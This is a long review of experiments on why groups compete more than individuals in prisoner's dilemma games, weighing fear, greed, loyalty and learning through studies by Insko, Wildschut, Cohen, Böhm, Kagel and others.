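In their first experiment, Insko and colleagues varied how trustworthy the opponent seemed. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with a trustworthy opponent, but how often they competed did not change significantly. Insko and colleagues suggest that players may have thought it unfair to take advantage of someone who deserved their trust.

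In the second experiment, they varied whether the two sides belonged to the same category. Both groups and individuals cooperated more when the other side shared their category, but groups also competed more. Each side could only cooperate, compete or withdraw, so fewer groups must have withdrawn, and some used their added confidence to exploit the other side. Groups behaved as the paradox predicts in only one of the two experiments, so more trust does not always lead to more exploitation. The effect may depend on why a side expects cooperation, since an opponent who has earned trust may seem to deserve fair treatment more than one who merely belongs to the same category.

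The second experiment also showed that the tendency of same-category groups to compete more than same-category individuals was stronger among participants who were prone to guilt. Neither fear nor simple selfishness explains this well. People prone to guilt should be less willing to exploit others for their own benefit, but they might be more willing to do it for their group if they would feel guilty about letting the group down.

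### How much of the effect is fear

The video-link experiment by Wildschut and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much fear affects choices in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Group members rated fear as a slightly more important reason for their choice than individuals did, and people who reported more fear competed more. But the average rating was below 3 out of 7 in every condition. When the researchers adjusted for fear, group members still competed significantly more than individuals. The difference was no longer significant when they adjusted for concern with winning instead.

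Fear ratings also did not rise with competition across the group conditions. Members who expected to discuss their choices with their own group afterwards competed 50% of the time, compared with 26% for members who expected their choices to stay private. Yet those who expected a discussion reported slightly less fear, with an average rating of 2.73 compared with 2.92. If members had used the ratings to justify competing, they would have had good reason to exaggerate their fear, because self-defence is a more respectable motive than greed.

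The strongest evidence that fear is not the only reason groups compete comes from games against opponents who always cooperate. The 2003 review by Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap between groups and individuals against these opponents than against ones who reciprocated. If groups competed only to protect themselves, the gap should shrink after a few rounds, once they saw that the opponent posed no threat. The dictator-game results support the same conclusion.

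Fear therefore probably explains only part of the effect. It helps explain why lone players become more competitive when they face a group, and why group representatives react badly to a disappointing gift that may have been an accident. But it does not explain why groups take advantage of opponents who keep cooperating, or why some groups respond to greater trust by competing more.

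## The view that groups compete out of greed, shielded by the group

Greed alone can't explain the discontinuity effect, even though groups that keep exploiting a cooperative opponent look greedy. These groups consist of the same kind of students who mostly cooperate when they play alone, so something about being in a group must make people greedier or make it easier to act on the greed they already feel.

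The three forms of shielded self-interest predict different results. If members support each other in selfish choices, a group should be easier to persuade to compete than to cooperate. If anonymity matters, members should compete less once outsiders can learn how each member voted. If members excuse selfish choices as favours to companions, which psychologists call altruistic rationalization, the excuse should work even if they never speak and their votes stay secret, as long as they share the gains.

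### Support from fellow members

In *Further Evidence for Mediation by Fear and Greed* (1993), Schopler and colleagues first tested whether groups would still compete more than individuals when the game included a safe choice. The gap was smaller with that choice but still significant.

They then ran two experiments on how members respond to advice. Trained role-players consistently urged either cooperation or competition. After each round, the groups learned what the other side had done, so they could tell whether their opponent was vulnerable to exploitation. The results were consistent with the idea that members tend to support immediate self-interest when the opponent is vulnerable. Fear can't easily explain this support, since a vulnerable opponent poses little threat.

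Few group members would give the same advice in every round, as a role-player does. Morgan and Tindale studied real disagreements among members by asking people in three-person groups for their individual choices before they discussed a joint one. Wildschut and colleagues report that when two members favoured competing and one favoured cooperating, the group competed in 91% of cases. When two favoured cooperating and one favoured competing, the group cooperated in only 48%. A lone competitor therefore won over the other two about half the time, far more often than a lone cooperator did.

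This asymmetry can make a group compete even when most of its members favour cooperating. Suppose that 15% of people favour competing, the average rate for individuals in the American experiments, and that people form groups of three at random. If each group followed its majority, only about 6% of groups would compete, because few would contain at least two people who favour competing. With Morgan and Tindale's percentages, about 22% would compete, still far below the 51% that American groups averaged. Persuasion could explain part of the gap, but to explain the rest, members would have to want to compete more than lone players do even before they start talking.

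Morgan and Tindale's result doesn't show which arguments persuaded people. A lone group member who favored competing might appeal to greed, but might also warn that the other side will cheat or point out that competing earns more whatever the other side does. The role-player experiments are better evidence for greed because the support depended on the opponent's weakness.

### Hiding from outsiders and from one's own group

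Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995), in *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, tested the effect of anonymity directly. Group members voted on their group's move in a version of the three-choice game. Some expected the other group to learn how each member had voted, and others did not. Those who expected their votes to be known competed less and cooperated more.

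Schopler and colleagues discussed several possible reasons for this. Members might feel ashamed to exploit people who will know what they did, or worry about meeting them later. They might also trust the other group more if they think its members are identifiable too. But trust alone is an unlikely explanation. In the trust experiment by Insko and colleagues, which also used a three-choice game, a more trustworthy opponent led people to cooperate more but did not significantly change how often they competed. The identifiable members seem to have held back from taking advantage of others, as the anonymity explanation predicts.

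Secrecy from their own group, by contrast, makes members compete less. *A Model for Understanding Positive Intergroup Relations Using the In-Group-Favoring Norm* (Montoya and Pinter, 2016) describes an experiment on influence within groups by Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner (2002). Participants sat in separate rooms and played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma as members of a three-person group facing another group. Some expected to discuss their votes with their group afterwards, while the others expected to leave separately without a discussion. Those who expected the discussion competed more and expressed more concern with maximising their group's earnings.

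Members who could leave without explaining themselves did not compete more, so secrecy does not always release greed. The effect of anonymity depends on whether it hides a vote from outsiders, who will probably disapprove of competing, or from fellow members, who may welcome it. The 2002 experiment also shows that a group can influence its members without anyone arguing for competing, because members can anticipate what their companions will think. They may already want to compete and expect support, or they may feel obliged to compete out of loyalty, and both motives would produce the same votes.

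### Self-interest as a favour to companions

Sharing earnings gives group members an excuse to exploit the other side, because doing so also makes money for the rest of their group. In the common-fate experiment in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, sets of three people competed more when they shared a common fate, which fits this explanation. But a common fate also makes people feel more like a unit, so the result can't show that they were using each other as an excuse.

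The video-link experiment by Wildschut and colleagues counts against a strong version of this view. All of its group members expected to share their earnings, so all of them had the excuse of helping their group. Yet those who expected their choices to stay private did not compete significantly more than individuals who expected the same. They also rated earning as much as possible about equally important, averaging 4.09 out of 7 compared with 4.01 for individuals. The excuse may still have some effect, but the effect seems weak without pressure or encouragement from others.

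Excuses should matter most to people who want to be selfish but dislike seeing themselves that way, but some evidence points instead to people who care about others. Wildschut and Insko cite negotiation research by Howard, Gardner and Thompson that compared people who emphasise their connections to others with people who emphasise their own uniqueness. Those who emphasised connections used power more generously when negotiating as individuals, but more exploitatively when negotiating as members of a group.

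*Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* (Pinter, Insko and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which some groups acted through a leader. Guilt-prone leaders who did not have to answer to their groups did not differ significantly from individuals in how much they competed. People who are prone to guilt have good reason to want an excuse, and these leaders could have told themselves that they were competing for the members' sake. Apparently few did so, or it was not enough to ease their consciences. Altruistic rationalization is therefore the least well supported of the three mechanisms.

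### Earning more and coming out ahead

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, competing serves both a wish for money and a wish to come out ahead. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1992), in *Individual-Group Discontinuity from the Differing Perspectives of Campbell's Realistic Group Conflict Theory*, designed a game with three choices to separate these motives. One choice gave a player a bigger lead but lower earnings.

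An invented example shows the difference between wanting money and wanting to win. Suppose the other side cooperates. Cooperating earns both sides 60, while competing earns the player 80 and the other side 20, a lead of 60. A third choice earns the player 70 and the other side nothing, a lead of 70. Someone who only wants money should compete, while someone who mainly wants to win should take the third choice and give up 10 to increase the lead.

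In the first of two experiments, groups chose both the option that maximised their own money and the option that maximised their lead more often than individuals did. In the second, players began to pursue a lead only after some experience of competitive relations, and merely being divided into categories was not enough to make them pay for one. They were reluctant at first partly because of the cost to themselves, and Insko and colleagues thought they also considered the choice too confrontational.

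Montoya and Pinter likewise argue that members mainly want to benefit their own group, and they cite research in which people preferred helping their own side to harming the other. They expect groups to be indifferent to outsiders who can neither help nor hinder them. The wish to win may still affect choices in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the same choice can bring a group both extra money and a lead over the other side. It may also grow as a conflict goes on, which single-round experiments can't detect.

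### Groups and individuals with unequal power

If groups make it easier to act on greed, people who can already exploit others safely may not need a group to do so. Researchers can study this with games in which one side has more power and therefore less to fear.

In a 1983 experiment that Wildschut and Insko describe, three groups of four people folded different origami products. The products earned the most money if the groups distributed them well. One group's products were the most valuable and the easiest to make, and that group could confiscate the others' work without bargaining. It earned more than the other groups and treated them with what Insko and his colleagues called "remarkable callousness". The experiment didn't compare groups with individuals, so it can't show that being a group made the powerful side callous.

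Schopler, Insko and colleagues added that comparison in 1991. The powerful player in their game earned 42 by competing and 33 by cooperating, whatever the weaker player did, and so had nothing to fear from the weaker player. Competing reduced the weaker player's earnings by 30. Groups of three competed more than individuals, and powerful players competed more than players in the ordinary game. The gap between groups and individuals did not differ significantly between the two games. However, the researchers analysed only the powerful side in the unequal game, and few real rivals are powerless against a stronger opponent.

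Wildschut and Insko's own experiment, published in 2025, included both sides and distinguished two sources of power. One is control over the other side's earnings (fate control, or social power), and the other is control over one's own earnings (reflexive control, or personal power). In the ordinary game, each side's choice changed the other's earnings by 40 and its own by 20. In one unequal game, the stronger side could change the weaker side's earnings by 40, but the weaker side could change the stronger side's by only 20. In the other, the stronger side could change its own earnings by 40, and the weaker side could change its own by 20.

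Each student played one round in one of these positions. Group members chose alone and could not encourage each other, so discussion could not have caused any difference between groups and individuals. The table shows the possible effects of each player's choice and how often the students competed. The "gain from mutual cooperation" is how much more the player earns if both sides cooperate than if both compete.

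| Player's position | Effect on own earnings | Effect on other side's earnings | Gain from mutual cooperation | Individuals competed | Groups competed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 20 | 40 | 20 | 43% | 69% |
| Less control over the other side | 20 | 20 | 20 | 65% | 68% |
| More control over the other side | 20 | 40 | 0 | 84% | 87% |
| Less control over own earnings | 20 | 40 | 20 | 54% | 74% |
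| More control over own earnings | 40 | 40 | 0 | 74% | 75% |

Across all five positions, groups competed 11 percentage points more often than individuals. Players competed 73% of the time in the unequal games and 57% of the time in the ordinary game. The stronger players accounted for this difference, competing 80% of the time compared with 65% for the weaker players (*p* = 0.003). The source of their power made no significant difference. Wildschut and Insko had tentatively expected control over others to increase competition more, because earlier questionnaire research had linked it to a willingness to exploit people. The same research had found that people who felt in control of their own lives were less exploitative.

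The stronger players may compete more because cooperation offers them less, even if power hasn't made them any greedier. This is a simpler explanation than greed, to which Wildschut and Insko attribute the behaviour. In the ordinary game, mutual cooperation leaves each player 20 better off than mutual competition. A player with more control over the other side gives up 20 by cooperating and gains only 20 if the other side cooperates too. A player with more control over their own earnings gives up 40 and gains 40. Neither earns more from mutual cooperation than from mutual competition, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for them.

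### Whether power narrows the gap

In the ordinary game, groups competed more often than individuals by 26 points, but among the stronger players, individuals competed nearly as often as groups. This fits the idea that a group mainly removes a restraint that powerful individuals have already lost.

But the statistical tests don't establish that the gap changes with power. A test across all five positions gave a *p*-value of 0.45. A more focused test, comparing the ordinary game with the four unequal positions combined, gave 0.15. If power made no difference to the gap, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 15% of experiments.

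The tests also do not show that the gap stays the same, because each percentage in the table comes from few students. A rough calculation from the table puts the true gap between about 5 and 47 percentage points in the ordinary game, and the average gap in the unequal positions between about −3 and 16. The ordinary gap could be more than 40 points larger than the unequal one or a few points smaller. The experiment therefore supports the claim that groups competed more across all the games combined, but it does not establish that they compete more when power is unequal, or that unequal power removes the difference.

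Besides the size of their experiment, Wildschut and Insko give another reason to doubt that they missed a change in the gap. The students' reported motives and expectations did not differ more between groups and individuals in the ordinary game than in the unequal games, and expectations differed more in the unequal games. Before choosing, students rated the other side on scales such as honest to dishonest. Groups were more suspicious than individuals only in the unequal games. In the ordinary game, groups averaged 3.27 and individuals 3.38 out of 7, where higher numbers mean more suspicion.

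Those ratings are also evidence against fear as the cause of the large gap in the ordinary game. In that game, groups competed 26 points more often than individuals but did not expect any worse of their opponents. The students gave the ratings before they chose, so they could not have adjusted the ratings to justify their choices.

A different pattern in the table may be worth testing. The only gaps above 3 points were in the ordinary game and among players with less control over their own earnings, where the gap was 20. In both positions, cooperating gives the other side more than the player gives up, and the player gains if both sides cooperate. Every other position lacks at least one of these features. Lone players may restrain themselves mainly when cooperation is clearly worthwhile, so in the other positions a group would have less restraint to remove. This is a guess made after seeing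 the results, and chance could easily produce such a pattern in cells this small.

### What concern with winning explains

After choosing, the students rated their reasons. Concern with winning was higher in groups than among individuals, in unequal games than in the ordinary one, and among stronger players than weaker ones. Competition followed the same pattern, and no other reason on the questionnaire matched that pattern so closely. Stronger and weaker players did not differ significantly in fear.

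Wildschut and Insko then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in competition between groups and individuals could come from a difference in their concern with winning. The analysis combines the size of that difference with the relation between concern with winning and competing. The estimated indirect effect was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.035 to 0.079. Because the analysis coded individuals as −1 and groups as 1, the estimated difference between them is twice that, or about 11 percentage points. The total gap was also 11 points, so concern with winning could account for all of it.

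The experimenters measured both the wish to win and the choice to compete but controlled neither, so the analysis can't show that the wish caused the choice. Students who had just chosen to compete might have reported a wish to win because it made sense of their choice. But this is unlikely to explain all of the difference in ratings between groups and individuals. Groups rated concern with winning about 0.9 points higher than individuals did. Given how strongly the ratings were related to choices, an 11-point difference in competing would by itself predict a rating difference of less than 0.2 points.

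The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Individuals rated how much they had wanted to earn more than "the other person", and group members rated how much they had wanted to earn more than the other group. People might be more willing to admit wanting their group to beat another group, as sports fans are, even if they want just as much to beat another person. To find out whether the wish to win causes competition, experimenters would have to change that wish directly and see whether people's choices change too.

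The analysis also doesn't rule out a desire for money. Groups cared more than individuals about earning as much as possible, and this motive was more strongly correlated with competing (0.51) than concern with winning was (0.43). Wildschut and Insko focused on winning because it also varied with power, while the desire for money did not, but both motives fit the difference between groups and individuals. The question asked group members about their group's earnings, so a high rating could come from someone who wanted the money for themselves or for the others.

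## The view that members compete out of loyalty to their own group

A member who wants money for her companions may believe that she owes it to them, and so may not think of herself as greedy. If people follow one moral rule when they deal with each other as individuals and another when they act for a group, a decent person could cooperate when acting alone and compete as a group member without feeling guilty about either.

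Cohen, Montoya and Insko (2006) develop this argument in *Group Morality and Intergroup Relations*. Moral codes tend to promote fairness and cooperation between individuals, but between groups the norm of favouring the ingroup applies, however much outsiders suffer. A member who gives up her companions' money to be fair to a rival group breaks this norm, much as someone who cheats a friend breaks the norm of fairness between individuals. Cohen and colleagues cite the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, who found that members of terrorist groups tended to be educated young men from caring, religious families. He concluded that the people least likely to do harm alone are sometimes the most able to do it as a group.

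The norm should matter mainly when a group can't gain without hurting the other side. One measure of this conflict of interest is the correlation between the two sides' payoffs across the four outcomes of a game. With payoffs of 80, 60, 40 and 20, the correlation is −0.8, close to the −1 of a game in which one side can gain only what the other loses. People can also perceive a conflict that doesn't exist. Members who see an interaction as a contest may compete even when both sides' earnings would rise and fall together.

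If members compete out of loyalty to their group, the most competitive should be conscientious people who are thinking of their companions or will have to face them. Greed should instead have the most effect on people with few scruples whose choices nobody can trace.

### Public and private choices

Wildschut and colleagues designed their video-link experiment to test how people act when they must answer to their own side. Earlier researchers had varied this accountability only among people acting for groups, so they couldn't tell whether having to explain a choice makes everyone more competitive. The new experiment included individuals too.

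The 236 participants, all women studying at the University of Southampton, played a single round. Some expected to meet the two other students on their side of the laboratory afterwards and discuss what each had chosen. Others expected to leave separately, with their choices still secret. Only group members would share their earnings with those two students. The table shows how often the students competed.

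| | Expected to discuss the choice | Expected the choice to stay private |
|---|---|---|
| **Group members** | 50% | 26% |
| **Individuals** | 14% | 17% |

Expecting a discussion hardly changed how often individuals competed, so the gap between groups and individuals was 36 points when participants expected a discussion and 9 points when they did not. The difference between those two gaps was only just significant (*p* = 0.041).

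To find out why, the researchers asked each student which choice she thought the other two on her side had wanted her to make. Among students who expected a discussion, about 55% of group members and 14% of individuals thought the others wanted them to compete. Among those who expected privacy, the figures were 50% and 22%. Group members therefore had similar beliefs about what the others wanted in both conditions, but they were far more likely to act on those beliefs if they expected to explain themselves.

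A mediation analysis gives a rough estimate of this effect. Averaged over the public and private conditions, being in a group raised the share of students who thought their side wanted competition by about 35 points. Among students who expected a discussion, those who held that belief were about 53 points more likely to compete than those who did not, after adjusting for whether they were in a group. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.53 gives about 18 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), half of the 36-point gap. Among students who expected privacy, the same calculation gives only about 6 points, and the interval includes zero.

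The students answered these questions after choosing, so a student who had just competed might have told herself that her companions wanted her to. She had more reason to tell herself this if she was about to meet them, and that alone could produce a stronger link between belief and choice in the public condition. The effect of accountability doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters decided who would expect a discussion.

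It is less clear that the students felt a moral duty. Wildschut and colleagues acknowledge that a member whose choice affects her companions' earnings might consider their interests only to win their approval and avoid trouble. The private condition gives this interpretation some support. Half of the group members in that condition thought their companions wanted them to compete, and competing would help those companions because they shared the earnings, yet only about a quarter competed. Most people with a strong sense of duty would presumably have acted on it even if nobody was going to ask about their choice.

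### Who is watching

The Southampton result counts against anonymity as a general explanation, because members competed more when their own side could identify them. But in the 1995 experiment by Schopler and colleagues, members competed less when the other group could identify them, so people seem to adjust to the audience they expect to face.

Facing the opponent also encourages restraint among individuals. Wildschut and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by De Cremer, Snyder and Dewitte in which people competed less in a social dilemma when they expected to meet their partners.

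Much less is known about an audience that belongs to neither side. The closest case in these experiments comes from Southampton, where some individuals expected to explain their choice to two strangers who had nothing to gain or lose from it. This made almost no difference, but individuals competed so rarely that competition had little room to fall. Another possibility is that an audience reminds people of two opposing norms, one of fairness and another, common in Western countries, that looking after oneself is sensible. It would be risky to assume from this result that making choices public to neutral observers has no effect on groups, which compete more.

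Outside the laboratory, a recorded vote may be visible to colleagues, rivals and the public at once. The experiments varied one audience at a time, so they can't show which audience would matter most. A member probably cares most about the people who can reward or punish her, and they are often on her own side.

Research on bargaining fits this view. Representatives who must answer to the people they represent make fewer concessions, use more contentious tactics and reach agreement less often, partly because they often assume their own side expects them to be tough. However, Gelfand and Realo found in 1999 that accountability had this effect only on representatives with weakly collectivist values, who put less weight on their ties to others. Accountability made strongly collectivist representatives more cooperative.

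The tasks in that study differed from the prisoner's dilemma, so the reversal might not occur in that game. If it does, accountability would push people to do whatever they think their side wants, which might not be competition. A group could then use the same pressure to get a fair agreement by making clear to its delegate that it wanted one.

### Leaders and guilt

In the leader experiments by Pinter and colleagues, leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than individuals did, even though members could see who was responsible for the group's choice. Pressure to benefit the group can explain this result, but anonymity within the group can't.

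The second experiment also considered how prone leaders were to guilt. Psychologists often measure this by asking people to imagine situations such as making fun of an absent friend, and to rate how likely they would be to apologise and say something good about the friend. Among guilt-prone leaders, those who didn't have to answer to their groups competed less than those who did. Pinter and colleagues conclude that guilt-prone leaders who were free of this accountability eliminated the discontinuity effect, although the lack of a significant difference between them and individuals doesn't prove that there was none. Freeing a leader from the group's control may not be enough to reduce competition, because a leader with fewer scruples might use that freedom to exploit the other side.

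If guilt-prone people compete in groups because they would feel guilty about letting their group down, they should still cooperate when playing alone. Ketelaar and Au (2003) found that guilt led people to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which supports the prediction about individuals. For group members, Cohen and colleagues describe work by Wildschut and Insko (2006) in which guilt-prone members competed more when their choices were public than when they were private.

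Cohen and colleagues then tested whether merely thinking about one's companions had a similar effect. They divided 66 students into groups of three, supposedly according to their taste in art, and put each student in a separate room. The students voted on a single move in a prisoner's dilemma with four choices, from full cooperation to full competition. Each step towards competition earned their own group 15 cents more and cost the other group 35 cents.

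Before voting, some students imagined how the other members of their group felt about the vote and how they would feel when they learned the result. The other students were told to think about the game in an objective and detached way. Among guilt-prone students, those who had imagined their fellow members' feelings competed more than those who had stayed detached. Among students with average or low guilt scores, the exercise made no significant difference.

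The students' reasons also fit the theory. Among guilt-prone students, those who had imagined their companions' feelings cared more about their own group's earnings and less about the two groups' joint earnings than those who had stayed detached. They did not report significantly more distrust, so there is no sign that the exercise made them afraid, but the distrust measure was too unreliable to rule that out.

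This is striking evidence for loyalty, but it comes from a small experiment, and the main comparison among guilt-prone students gave a *p*-value just under 0.04. The experiment also had no condition without instructions, so thinking about companions may have made guilt-prone students more competitive, or staying detached may have made them less so. In her doctoral dissertation, Cohen again concluded that empathy for one's own group is likely to harm relations with another group, whether or not the other group has provoked it. Empathy for the other group seems to improve relations only when there has been no provocation.

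The guilt experiments suggest that conscience makes people more responsive to whichever obligation they have in mind, so its effect on competition depends on which obligation that is. The researchers varied accountability and empathy themselves and predicted what guilt-prone people would do, which makes the idea easier to refute than if they could decide afterwards which obligation a participant had been thinking of.

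### Why an argument for competing persuades a group

Loyalty may also explain why discussion favours competition. In *Group vs Individual Performance in Mixed-Motive Situations*, Morgan and Tindale (2002) had participants reach an agreement in a bargaining task, as two individuals, two groups of three, or a group and an individual. Participants could then keep or break the agreement, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Groups earned more points than individuals in the bargaining, so they were able to find a good deal. But they were more competitive afterwards, even when the bargaining task had been cooperative.

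In the groups of three, a lone member in favour of competing persuaded the other two far more often than a lone cooperator did. Morgan and Tindale thought an argument could win over a majority if it appealed to something all members already accepted. Wildschut and colleagues suggest that, in a conflict with another group, members already accept the ingroup-favouring norm. Someone who says "we should get the most we can for ourselves" sounds loyal, while someone who wants to protect the other side has to explain why outsiders should come before friends.

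But the same sentence could appeal to greed, so loyalty is only one plausible reason for the asymmetry. Morgan and Tindale also inferred that groups had different motives for breaking the agreement when they faced an individual than when they faced another group. A single norm of favouring one's own side doesn't explain why those motives would depend on the opponent.

### Belonging to a category

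People may side with their own group even when its other members don't benefit from their choices or talk to them. Psychologists can create "minimal groups" by sorting strangers according to something trivial, such as which of two painters they prefer. Böhm, Rothermund and Kirchkamp (2013), in *Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, used this method to separate the effect of group identity from that of shared earnings. Participants played either one against one or three against three, and in each arrangement the experimenters led some of them to think of themselves as members of a category. This increased competition in both arrangements.

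A second experiment used a game in which each side's choice affects only the other side's earnings. Competing can put a player ahead of her opponent, but it can't raise her own earnings or protect her from exploitation. Böhm and colleagues attributed the effect of the categories to a stronger wish to earn more than opponents from the other category.

An earlier dissertation, Böhm's *When does the sheep become a wolf?* (2010), also found that group identity can matter without shared earnings. In both a prisoner's dilemma and an ultimatum game, thinking of oneself as a group member was enough to reduce cooperation, while sharing earnings was not. The last of its four experiments suggested that discussion within a group may itself create a sense of group identity. If so, some of the competition that other researchers attribute to persuasion may come from that sense of identity.

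These results seem to contradict the 1992 experiment by Insko, Schopler and their colleagues, in which dividing people into categories did not by itself make them pursue a lead over the other side. But those players had to give up money to gain a lead, and players in the later game did not. People may want their own category to come out ahead, but not enough to pay for it. It is harder to explain why, in the later experiments on common fate, sharing an outcome increased competition and similarity had no consistent effect. The researchers created their groups in different ways, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

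Whether the effect of categories counts as "loyalty" depends partly on how the word is defined. In a one-against-one game with separate earnings, competing brings no money to anyone else in the player's category, so players can't be competing out of a duty to provide for companions. They seem to have wanted their own kind to win. But in the empathy experiment by Cohen and colleagues, concern for the group's earnings predicted competition better than concern with winning did when the analysis included both. The two motives were correlated, so the comparison is uncertain, but wanting to provide for one's group and wanting it to win may be separate sources of competition.

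### Helping one's own side and harming the other

It also matters whether loyal members want to hurt the other side or merely accept the harm as a result of helping their own. In much of history, loyalty and the wish to hurt outsiders have gone together. Cohen and colleagues studied this with a database of 186 mostly preindustrial societies, using ratings that other researchers had made from ethnographers' descriptions. Of the 69 societies with information on both loyalty and attitudes to war, 50 had high or especially high loyalty to the local community, and 33 of those valued and enjoyed war against outsiders. Of the 19 with low or moderate loyalty, only 6 did.

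The loyal societies fought other societies more often, but loyalty had no significant relation to how often communities within the same society fought each other, so the loyal societies were not simply more violent. Loyalty accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much societies valued war. Hostility could also cause loyalty, since a common enemy can make people loyal. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that loyalty and hostility strengthen each other.

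Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, separated the two motives with a new game. Each member can give up some of her own money to benefit her group, with or without harming the other group. A purely selfish member would keep the money, so the game is a cleaner test of loyalty than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which a member who helps her group also helps herself. Members gave up money mainly to help their own group. The wish to harm the other group played a much smaller part when they could help their own without doing so.

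That is encouraging, but the groups were artificial, and people can be hostile without openly attacking anyone. Weisel and Böhm, in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, repeated the test with football fans and supporters of political parties. They added a version in which members could benefit their own group with or without also helping the other group. In this version, hostility became an important motive, especially between groups that strongly disliked each other. People were more willing to deny a rival group a benefit than to go out of their way to hurt it.

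In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, competing can be seen either as harming the other side or as refusing to help it. With payoffs of 80, 60, 40 and 20, competing reduces the other side's payoff by 40. But a player can just as accurately describe cooperating as giving up 20 so that the other side receives 40 more, and competing as only a refusal to give. A group that thinks of it as a refusal may feel that it has harmed nobody, particularly if its members believe that their first duty is to each other.

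## The view that groups reason about payoffs and learn to cooperate

On one view, groups differ from individuals mainly because their members talk, which helps them work out what is best for their group. Discussion should then make groups more competitive in a single round but more cooperative in a long relationship, where competing may provoke the other side to compete too. Explanations based on fear, greed and loyalty alone don't predict that groups will ever cooperate more than individuals.

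Some support for this view comes from other games. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed economic experiments and concluded that groups come closer than individuals to the predictions of standard game theory, while biases, limited reasoning and social considerations affect individuals more. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) describes one of their examples, the "beauty contest" game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever picks closest to half the average of the others' numbers. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, picks 25. Someone who expects the others to pick 25 picks about 12, and if everyone continues this reasoning to the end, everyone picks 0. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals, so they seem to think further ahead.

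Talking helps more with some problems than with others. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reports that groups usually beat the average individual on problems with a right answer, especially if members recognise the answer as soon as somebody says it. But in one experiment it reviews, groups were worse than individuals at abandoning a failing project they had already invested in.

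In a single round, the argument for competing is easy to prove, because anyone can see in the payoff table that competing earns more. The argument for cooperating over many rounds depends on a guess about what the other side will do, which nobody can check in advance. Lone competitors may have been so persuasive in Morgan and Tindale's groups of three because their argument was easier to prove.

### Competition without discussion

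In a 2007 review, Wildschut and Insko judged that fear and greed fitted the evidence better than discussion did, although they thought a complete explanation was still missing. Their later experiment with unequal power and the Southampton experiment are further evidence against discussion as the explanation. In both, group members competed more than individuals although they had not discussed their choices, so talking can't have improved their understanding of the game.

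Results from repeated games are also hard to explain on this view. Players in the psychologists' standard procedure expect more rounds, so groups that reason well should see that cooperation is worth protecting. Yet groups competed about half the time, and in Takemura and Yuki's experiment the gap in cooperation between groups and individuals did not narrow significantly.

However, ten rounds against one opponent may be a poor test of learning. If a group competes at the start, its opponent will probably compete in return, and the group never finds out how the rounds would have gone if it had begun by cooperating. To find out, it would need to start again with a new opponent.

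### Ten rounds and then a new opponent

Kagel and McGee gave players that chance. They had 52 individuals and 51 two-person teams play matches of ten rounds, with a new opponent in each match. Individuals played individuals and teams played teams. Each side earned 105 units in a round if both cooperated and 75 if both competed. If only one competed, it earned 175 and the other earned 5.

Cooperation is harder to justify when players know which round is the last. If both sides foresee that competing will earn more in the tenth and final round, cooperating in the ninth can't secure cooperation in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two selfish players, each certain that the other reasons this way, would compete throughout and earn 750 each.

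But suppose a player expects the opponent to cooperate until somebody competes. Competing from the start then earns 175 + 9 × 75 = 850. Cooperating for nine rounds and competing in the tenth earns 9 × 105 + 175 = 1,120. A calculating player with this expectation should therefore cooperate until the last round and then compete.

Teams came closer to that pattern than individuals did. Cooper and Kagel, who compare these results with those of their own later experiment, report that in the first round of the first match, both sides cooperated in 12.0% of pairs of teams and 46.2% of pairs of individuals. By the last match in the comparison, the first-round figures were 52.0% for teams and 38.5% for individuals. But in the last round, 9.8% of teams cooperated, compared with 26.9% of individuals. If the teams had merely become kinder, they should have cooperated more in the last round too.

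In the first match, inexperienced teams behaved much like the psychologists' groups. Neither side knew anything about the other in the opening round, so the share of players who cooperated should be roughly the square root of the share of pairs in which both did. By this estimate, about 35% of teams and 68% of individuals cooperated. The 33-point gap is close to the average in the American psychology experiments, but here it reversed within a single session.

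### Matches with no known end

Cooper and Kagel kept the same payoffs but removed the fixed ending. After every round there was a 90% chance of another, so a match lasted ten rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. They recruited 104 students to play as individuals and 116 to play in 58 teams of two. Each member of a team received the team's full payoff.

In this game, whether cooperating earns more than competing depends on trust. Suppose the opponent follows "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other side competes and then competing for the rest of the match. Against this opponent, a player who always cooperates can expect 10 × 105 = 1,050. A player who competes from the start earns 175 once and then 75 in each of an expected nine further rounds, for a total of 850, which is 200 less. Against an opponent who always competes, a player who tries cooperating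 once and then gives up earns 75 − 5 = 70 less than one who competes from the start.

If a player thinks the opponent follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always competes, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 200*p* > 70(1 − *p*), so *p* only needs to be above about 0.26. The threshold rises as the chance of another round falls. If that chance is below 70%, competing is better even against an opponent who is certain to follow grim trigger.

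The table shows the percentage of pairs in which both sides cooperated in the first round of a match, for both experiments.

| Match length | Players | First match | Matches 1–3 | Later matches | Last match compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | Individuals | 46.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| Ten rounds | Teams | 12.0 | 26.7 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Uncertain | Individuals | 19.2 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
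| Uncertain | Teams | 10.3 | 19.5 | 43.3 | 55.2 |

In the matches of uncertain length, the early gap is weak evidence for a discontinuity effect. The difference between 3 of 29 pairs of teams and 10 of 52 pairs of individuals could easily be due to chance. The evidence that teams improved faster is stronger, though not overwhelming. A conservative test that treats each session as one observation gave a *p*-value of 0.075, while regressions that allowed for the length of earlier matches and the players' experience gave values below 0.05. The same pattern appeared in both experiments, which strengthens the evidence.

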